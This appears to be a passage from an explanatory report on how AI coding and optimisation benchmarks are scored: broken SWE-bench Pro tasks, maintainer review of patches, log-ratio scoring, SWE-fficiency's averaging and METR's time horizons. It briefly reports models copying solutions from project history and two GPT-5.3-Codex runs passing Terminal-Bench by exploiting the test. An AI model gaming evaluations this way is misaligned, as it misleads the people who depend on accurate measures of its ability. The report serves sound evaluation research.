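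The same agent, with the same patches, might therefore score 62% after one correction and 85% to 91% after the other. This difference is far larger than the gaps among the top ten agents, which Dong and colleagues found to be statistically tied.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

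An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, panels of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

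If 30% of tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best score was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks by the agents' count and at least 105 by the engineers'. There are several ways to pass a broken task:

- Some broken tasks are too easy. Their tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete patches can pass. This was the most common label from the engineers on 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents put it at 4.1%. Without those tasks, the ceiling rises to between 75% and 77%.
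- A model can guess or infer an unstated requirement, as on Verified.
- A model can find the answer. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in June, because some models had copied the solution from the project's history of changes.

It is unclear how much copying contributed to the 80.3%. OpenAI found fewer signs that models had memorised Pro than Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

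The broken tasks can account for only part of the rise. Even if the first model had failed them all and the last had passed them all, they would have added only 27 or 34 points, depending on which count is right. At least 23 of the 57 points must have come from tasks in which the reviewers found no serious flaw, although copying or exposure could have raised scores on those tasks too.

When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, the index score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76. Codex moved ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73, though neither model had changed.

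### What project maintainers would accept

A patch that passes the tests must still satisfy the project's maintainers. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 tasks. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written a patch. In the main comparison, they judged only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

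Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 points below the test score on average, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

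The test scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' measure, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. On scikit-learn, the maintainers' measure rose faster. METR calls the evidence for a difference in speed weak and regards the difference in level as much better established.

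Maintainers can also notice progress that the tests miss. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which doesn't raise the score of a patch that already passes the tests.

The study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

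METR also checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. Aggarwal and Hu found that 61% of failed patches passed looser tests. The results may differ because Aggarwal and Hu looked only at tasks with suspicious tests, and because METR's maintainers could reject a working patch for poor style. METR's sample was also small and not random.

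### The harness

Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both effects are larger than the 6-point rise in the best score over the six months before OpenAI's audit.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly after Epoch upgraded its harness, software environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch re-ran the key models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results. A curve that mixed old and new results would show a jump that month.

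A faulty setup can also expose the answers to the model. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench because its test environment contained the project's later history, including the fixes. Epoch deletes that history and blocks internet access.

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety runs every model on SWE-bench Pro with the same harness. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it can understate what a model achieves in the product its developer built for it.

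### The case for automatic tests

Despite these problems, automatic tests have advantages over human review. METR (2025) points out that they can be reused, run quickly and don't require anyone to read the code. They also apply the same standard every time, whereas METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. When researchers find a bad test, they can fix it and rescore years of patches, as Aggarwal and Hu did without running any agents.

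The tasks are also closer to real work than programming puzzles. Brand and Denain argue that very high scores on Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. About 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, so the benchmark barely tests whether a model can design a system or work from vague requirements.

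METR's study gives some idea of how well test scores track usefulness. It converted test results and maintainers' judgments into time horizons, though these estimates are rough because the tasks varied little in length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the longest horizon on both measures, at 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was last or tied for last on both. GPT-5 ranked second based on the tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last based on the maintainers' judgments, at 2 minutes. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, a difference the tests could not detect.

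## Optimisation contests scored by pass/fail and by degree

Optimisation benchmarks set tasks whose results can nearly always be improved, such as shortening a delivery route or speeding up a program. They record a quantity for every run, like route length or running time, even if the published score is only pass or fail. Dong and colleagues used these records to test how much of benchmark saturation comes from the scoring method. They took runs that other teams had released and scored each one in several ways.

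### ALE-Bench

Their main case is ALE-Bench, a benchmark that Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) built from 40 problems in programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In one problem, a program must choose a fixed number of deliveries from a long list and find a short route that visits each pickup point before its drop-off point. Nobody knows the best possible answer, so AtCoder ranks the entries by score. About 1,000 people enter a typical contest, so testers can rank a model's program against human ones.

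Raw scores have different units in each contest, so AtCoder converts a contestant's rank into a "performance" figure, usually between 0 and 3,500, by a method similar to chess ratings. ALE-Bench's main score is the average performance over all problems, and the human average is 1,260.

AtCoder also gives its contestants an overall rating, which rewards high results without penalising low ones. When o4-mini-high had four hours to improve its programs, its average performance put it in the top 22.3% of humans and its rating put it in the top 11.8%. Imajuku and colleagues recommend judging AI systems by average performance, because one exceptional result can inflate the rating.

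### Tiers instead of ranks

Because the choice of tasks can produce small gaps between agents, Dong and colleagues group agents into tiers, which are sets of agents that the benchmark cannot tell apart:

1. The best agent leads the first tier.
2. Each agent further down the ranking is compared with the leader of the current tier on the same tasks.
3. If it is significantly worse, it starts a new tier and becomes its leader. Otherwise it joins the current one.

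To decide what counts as significantly worse, the researchers shuffle the agents' names within each task and see how large a difference chance alone produces. They set the threshold so that ten equally good agents would have about a 5% chance of any false split.

On ALE-Bench's official score, the top ten of 145 models form three tiers. When the researchers marked the same runs pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, the top ten became a single tier. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Of all the runs, 47.8% beat the median human, but the pass/fail score doesn't measure by how much.

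Two further scores showed that the lost information was in how far runs beat the median human. A score with partial credit below the median human and no extra credit above it still gave one tier, while a score with pass/fail marking below the median human and extra credit for the margin above it gave all three. Forty problems are too few to be sure of exactly three tiers, but the result does not depend on just a few of them. When the researchers resampled the problems at random, pass/fail always gave one tier and the finer score gave at least two in 99.6% of samples.

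For ALE-Bench, the *Software Engineering* page of Stanford AIMS Lab's public database records only whether the judge accepted each program. By that measure, o4-mini-high scores 0.98 and the much newer Claude Fable 5 scores 0.96.

### A higher pass mark

When a benchmark saturates, developers usually replace it with a harder one. Dong and colleagues could partly test this approach by raising the pass mark on the same problems. They split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

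| Scoring rule | Earlier models: tiers in top ten | Earlier models with zero on every problem | Later models: tiers in top ten | Later models with zero on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 9% | 1 | 0% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 | 73% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per problem | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |
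| Log-ratio score (explained below) | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |

Sakana AI, which helped to create ALE-Bench, reports that its agent won a live AtCoder contest against 804 people, using several models and about $1,300 of computing. But a pass mark set at the winner's score separates only the very best recent models and gives most others zero. The mark that worked best for the earlier models no longer separates the later ones. Each mark shows differences within only one range of ability, so raising it to separate stronger models hides the differences among weaker ones.

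The later top ten still tied even when each problem had its own mark, set at the level that half the earlier models reached. Using several marks per problem did separate them, because a run earns more credit for each mark it passes. The experiment tested only changes to the mark, whereas a real new version of a benchmark would also add tasks, which might separate models in other ways.

The choice of pass mark can greatly change a benchmark's scores. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain et al., 2025) tests models on 102 tasks in speeding up real software. It counts a run as a success if the code is correct and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. If correctness alone were enough, Claude 4.0 would have scored about 70% and o4-mini 45%. At the official mark both scored under 5%, which reduced the gap between them from about 25 points to less than 5.

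### The log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues propose a continuous score and derive its form from two requirements. Let J be the measured quantity, such as a running time, J_base its value for a baseline solution, and J_ref its value for a human or expert reference.

1. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it can depend only on the ratio x = J / J_base.
2. When two improvements multiply, their credit should add: f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).
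3. The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are f(x) = k × log(x).
4. The reference should score 1, which fixes k at 1 / log(J_ref / J_base).

The result is:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

A run that is invalid or no better than the baseline scores 0, and no run can score more than 3. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a baseline program takes 60 seconds and an expert's version takes 15, which is four times as fast. A run that takes 7.5 seconds is eight times as fast as the baseline and scores log(8) / log(4), or 1.5. The table compares this score with pass/fail and with two linear scores, all of which give the baseline 0 and the expert 1.

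| Running time (seconds) | Pass/fail | Linear in time saved | Linear in speed | Log-ratio, limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 15 (expert) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| 3.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.32 | 39.67 | 3.00 |

Every doubling of speed adds 0.5 to the log-ratio until it nears the limit. The two linear scores differ for the same runs, whereas the log-ratio is the same whether J is a time or a speed.

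The limit of 3 stops one task from dominating the average. In one optimisation task from another benchmark, the expert made the program only 1.001 times as fast. Without a limit, a run that doubled the program's speed would score about 693 on that task. On ALE-Bench the limit affects only 4% of runs. A few tasks can also dominate linear scores, and 5% of the tasks there account for 79% of the total linear score, compared with 11% for the log-ratio.

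The second requirement, that equal multiplications of speed earn equal credit, is a choice about what to value. Someone who pays for computing by the second may care more about the 30 seconds saved by the first doubling of speed than the 15 saved by the next. If the requirement is accepted, the derivation gives a reason for the scale that does not depend on the shape of the resulting curve.

*AI4AI-Bench* takes logarithms because one of its tasks uses perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and is the exponential of the loss. A submission that cut perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 closed 71% of the distance to a perfect score when measured in perplexity, but only 30% when measured in loss.

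### Where finer credit did not help

Dong and colleagues rescored runs from four other sources. AlgoTune tests agents on speeding up numerical programs, SWE-fficiency on speeding up software libraries, and MLE-bench on machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The fourth source is METR's set of tasks. The last four columns of the table give the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

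| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference (%) | Official score | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | 70.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | not available |

MLE-bench officially scores runs by whether they would have won a medal, and this already separated the best agents well. Finer credit made the ranking less clear, because some Kaggle scores take extreme values that add noise to the average. Credit for results beyond the reference helped mainly where many runs had already passed it. The ALE-Bench result is therefore the strongest evidence for the method, and AlgoTune provides weaker support.

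SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous and can reward a model for beating the expert, but it separated the models worst of all because of how it averages the tasks.

### One bad task among 498

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, score each task by the model's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert makes a program five times as fast and the model makes it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio r is 0.24. They combine the 498 ratios with a harmonic mean:

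score = 498 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r₄₉₈)

If a model's speedup is less than 0.001 of the expert's, the benchmark counts the ratio as 0.001. Suppose a model matches the expert on 497 tasks and gets this minimum on one more. Its score, a harmonic mean, is 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.998. If a patch fails its tests, the benchmark treats the program as no faster than before, so failures lower the score most on tasks where the expert's speedup was very large. The largest was about 249,000-fold. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the tasks but scored only 0.148.

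Ma and colleagues chose a ratio over the percentage of tasks solved because a percentage starts near 0, ends near 100 and leaves little room to compare systems once they match the experts. They consider the harmonic mean the most appropriate way to average speedups. If all the experts' programs took equally long, the score would be their total running time divided by that of the model's programs, so one extremely slow program would dominate the total. But large speedups earn little credit. The harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by the sum of the speedups' reciprocals. Compared with a run that matches the expert's, one ten times as fast lowers that sum by 0.9, while one at the minimum speedup raises it by 999.

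Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, measured how much this matters. For each of eight models, the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for a third of it.

Chen and colleagues also compared the eight models' official ranks on SWE-fficiency and GSO. The two benchmarks disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models, and GPT-5 was second on one and seventh on the other. When they applied GSO's pass/fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the disagreements fell to six. The scoring rule therefore explains some of the difference, and differences in the tasks and runs explain the rest.

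Finally, they kept the harmonic mean but raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, to limit how much a poor result on one task could lower the overall score.

| Model | GSO: tasks passed (%) | SWE-fficiency: official score | SWE-fficiency: minimum ratio of 0.5 | SWE-fficiency: tasks where it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 259 |
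| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6 | 0.102 | 0.888 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 | 0.106 | 0.818 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 0.031 | 0.613 | 38 |

The change gave six of the eight models a different rank and put the top four in the same order as on GSO. Chen and colleagues do not claim that 0.5 is the right minimum. A user who cannot tolerate a severe slowdown may prefer the official score, although it mostly measures a model's worst few results.

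Ma and colleagues found that repeated timings changed the scores by less than 0.5%, and concluded that the differences in rank were real. This shows that each patch's timing is stable, but not that the ranking would hold on another set of tasks, and Dong and colleagues' single tier suggests that it might not. The expert's result can also shift with the hardware. When Chen and colleagues reran the experts' patches on four types of machine, the patches met the benchmark's own standard every time on only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498.

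GSO also uses a harmonic mean, but within each task, where it stops a patch from scoring well by greatly speeding up one workload while slowing down another. If a patch makes one workload ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, the geometric mean is a tenfold speedup, while the harmonic mean gives 0.2, a slowdown. This sensitivity to bad results also makes SWE-fficiency's overall ranking unstable.

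### Neighbours on SWE-bench Verified

Dong and colleagues found a second problem with pass/fail scores, which arises even where no run can go beyond the reference. On SWE-bench Verified, the errors in the tests are larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten. Those gaps are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two of the 500 tasks. The strengthened tests from SWE-ABS rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's passing patches, and that share varied between agents by about 2 points.

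Correcting the errors reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty that had not been tied. When the researchers instead deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, about eight pairs also changed places, so the reversals are little evidence that the original scores had ranked the wrong agents higher. The order of neighbours was mostly noise, and almost any change of that size would have rearranged it. The correction did change the leading tier, cutting it from 23 agents to five.

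The leaderboard no longer separates its leaders. The range of the top ten scores fell from 19.2 points in September 2024 to 3.6 points two years later, and the number of tiers among them fell from three to one.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different test. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differed significantly. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 could affect their order. The method can find differences when they are large enough, since it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of systems. Liu and colleagues caution that a statistical tie does not prove that two agents are equally good.

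### Terminal-Bench with the numbers left in

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents 89 tasks to complete through a computer's command line. In one, an agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new query's running time, checks whether it is below a limit and discards the time. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks compare a quantity with a limit in this way.

They reran 13 of these tasks, changing the tests only so that they printed the quantity. Four models attempted each task three times, a total of 156 runs. Under pass/fail scoring, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied, while GPT-5.3-Codex differed significantly.

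The three tied models performed very differently on some tasks. On an investment portfolio optimisation task, every run by all three passed, but Opus 5's typical program was 10.9 times as fast as the reference solution, while the other two models' typical programs were 1.3 times as fast. On a task that involved recovering a damaged model, the typical error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a more than 35-fold difference.

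These differences did not make the overall ranking much clearer. The finer score separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail separated three. The extra pair was Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the difference between them was no longer significant when the researchers counted only passing runs. With three attempts per task, the evidence for differences on particular tasks is stronger than the evidence for an overall ranking.

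The printed numbers also helped reveal two GPT-5.3-Codex runs that had passed by exploiting the test, because both had unusual results. Pass/fail scoring also hides differences in token use. Among six tied agents on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the typical number of tokens per run varied 7.3-fold.

Many pass/fail tasks have no underlying measurement that could give a finer score. Dong and colleagues checked 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found none that compared a measurement with a limit. A finer score for software repairs would need a different kind of task or a separate measure of quality.

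### Rankings and trends

Most of this evidence concerns how models rank at one time, and a ranking can stay the same while the scores behind it change greatly. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, passes a run if it scores at least 85%. With a threshold of 75%, 53.9% of runs pass, but with a threshold of 95%, only 7.4% do. Yet thresholds between 75% and 90% produce rankings that have a correlation of at least 0.94 with the official one. Within that range, the choice of threshold would matter little to someone choosing an agent, but it can greatly change how close agents appear to be to reliable work.

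The scoring method can also change how fast models appear to improve without changing which model is ahead. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, all-or-nothing scores were 21.7 to 35.9 points lower than partial-credit scores, and the gap was largest for weaker models. If a laboratory's models improved enough to shrink the gap from 35.9 to 21.7 points, their all-or-nothing score would rise about 14 points more than their partial-credit score.

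The averaging rule can reverse a trend. On SWE-fficiency's official score, Anthropic fell from 0.225 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.155 with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI fell slightly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. With the minimum ratio raised to 0.5, both companies' newer models score higher than their older ones. The newer models also beat the expert on more tasks. Both calculations use the same runs, so the reversal comes entirely from the weight given to a few very poor results.

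Dong and colleagues did not plot their scores against release dates, so their tiers do not show whether progress on ALE-Bench was fast, slow or steady. The tiers do show that a curve based on the median-human mark would have little room left to rise, however much the models improved. If the first four running times in the log-ratio example came from four successive models, the first of the table's four scores would show a single leap, the second a slowdown, the third an acceleration and the fourth a steady rise.

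Testing the real trend would require the same tasks and harness for every model, reliable release dates and fixed references. The researchers had to estimate the release dates of 63 of their 95 later models. To test a way of keeping the scale fixed when the tasks change, they divided ALE-Bench into an easier "old" version and a harder "new" one, ran three reference agents on both, and used the results to link the two scales. The linked scores were within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy they would have got by rerunning every old model, so a progress curve could continue across a change of benchmark without an artificial jump.

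## METR's time horizon and the estimated pace of progress

Linking two versions of a benchmark keeps its curve continuous, but the scores still have no meaning outside the test. METR's time horizon instead measures models in a familiar unit, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues defined the 50% horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In their data, the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

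*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls the resulting graph the most famous chart in AI and says it might soon be obsolete. Forecasters rely on it heavily. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January she used the trend to predict a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered that much too low, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

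### From task times to a trend line

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without a reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
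3. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that gives the probability of success on a task of any length.
4. METR finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, plots it against the model's release date on a logarithmic axis, and fits a straight line through the leading models. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

If t is the human time for a task, the curve in the third step is:

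p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

The fit chooses two numbers for each model. One is h, the 50% horizon, since p is 0.5 when t equals h. The other is the slope b, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. The table applies the formulas to three models that all have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

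| Slope b | Predicted success on 1-minute tasks (%) | 80% horizon (hours) | Predicted success on 48-hour tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.4 | 0.75 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 98.1 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 1 | 99.9 | 3 | 20 |

Models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ fourfold in their 80% horizons. The 80% figure comes from the same h and b as the 50% figure, so it is not a separate measurement. One of the project's main researchers points out in a METR post that a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can get a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

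A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested, which is mostly software. When METR applied the method to using a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

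### New tasks and a new doubling time

In January 2026, METR replaced its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 existing models. The table shows the doubling times before and after the change, with the yearly growth each implies.

| Period | Old suite: doubling time (days) | Old suite: growth per year | New suite: doubling time (days) | New suite: growth per year |
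|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 4.6-fold | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 10-fold | 89 | 17-fold |

The faster growth since 2023 came mainly from lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models.

| Model | Old 50% horizon (minutes) | New 50% horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
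| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 61 times as long on the new one. The two models came out 29 months apart, so judging by this pair alone, the horizon doubled every 6.2 months on the old suite and every 4.9 months on the new one.

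The estimated doubling time since 2019 did not change, but METR had not tested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. It combined the old estimates for those models with new estimates for later ones, and the points now fit a straight line slightly less well.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, and so a somewhat different trend. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only weak evidence that the two estimates agree, because the interval accounts for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

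At the same time, METR switched its harness from its own Vivaria software to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the old tasks, the switch lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes. On the new tasks, it made little difference to the three models that METR ran on both harnesses. METR therefore attributes most of the revision to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs.

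### Short tasks and a 12-hour horizon

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR explains that the procedure had included a penalty on steep slopes (a form of regularisation), which made every curve a little too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

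The slope matters so much because the suite has few tasks near the strongest models' horizons and none longer than 30 hours. To see how much short tasks affected the result for Claude Opus 4.6, METR counted every attempt at a task of under 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

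This happens because the fitting method picks the values of h and b that make the observed results most probable. Each failure adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the success rate the curve predicts for that task. On a one-minute task, the steepest curve in the first table predicts almost certain success, so a single failure adds about 6.6. The flattest curve predicts a 96.4% success rate, so the same failure adds only 3.3. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore push the fit towards a flat curve.

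If two curves pass through the same point above 50%, the flatter one crosses 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model succeeds on 75% of three-hour tasks, a curve through that point with a slope of 0.6 reaches 50% at 18.7 hours, while one with a slope of 0.9 reaches it at 10.2 hours. With plenty of tasks of 10 to 50 hours, the data would show which curve was right. Without them, the model's failures on tasks of a few minutes partly determine its estimated success on day-long tasks.

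The published figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. When METR removed the short failures, the slope rose to about 0.9. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially with this change, probably because that model was closest to the limit of the suite.

METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, and it would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

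### A few tasks and several hours

Other choices moved the estimate by at least as much. METR has published about 15% of its tasks and kept the rest private. It is reasonable to estimate the horizon with or without the public tasks, and for most models the two 50% horizons are within 5 to 10% of each other. For Opus 4.6, however, leaving out the public tasks cuts the horizon by 40%.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
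|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks, short failures counted as successes | about 9 h |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task times | 5 h 20 min |

A few public tasks about improving machine-learning systems accounted for almost all of the drop on private tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of task.

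A separate adjustment corrects for errors in task times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include many whose lengths are overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that can do them. To correct for this, METR adds more error to the times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. It considers the result very uncertain and could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

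METR responds to doubts about its modelling by saying that most reasonable choices give estimates within the intervals it already publishes. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes every estimate in the table. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and the intervals already account for it. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that "12 hours" is not precise to the nearest hour.

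### Whether ten times as long is always as hard

A straight line on the chart means that the horizon grows by the same factor in each period. It would also mean steady progress in ability if each doubling of human time made tasks harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

The analysis used item response theory, the family of methods for analysing exams to which the Rasch model belongs. These methods estimate the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A common version is:

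log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − d)

Here θ is ability, d is difficulty and a is discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Fithian modeled a task's difficulty as a flexible curve of the time humans take to complete it, instead of a straight line.

The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Thirty-minute tasks were therefore not much harder for AI than 3-minute tasks, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better than the standard horizons did.

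The leading models crossed this flat range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour in early 2025. Some of the fast growth in that period may therefore come from the scale. But the flat range cannot explain the growth after that, because Fithian found the usual relation between time and difficulty at those longer task lengths. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

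### Four shapes that fit the same past

Even if everyone accepted the individual horizons, they could disagree about the curve through them. An independent analyst fitted METR's January data, which ran up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with an item response model and four assumptions about how ability changes over time:

- a straight line, which makes the horizon grow exponentially;
- a quadratic curve, which makes it grow faster than exponentially;
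- a power law, which could bend either way but also came out faster than exponential;
- a saturating curve, which levels off.

All four curves fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results were too close to separate them, and their predicted probabilities were equally accurate. But under the saturating curve, the horizon almost never reaches one month, while under the other three it eventually passes any length, though at very different dates. The choice among them therefore depends mainly on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

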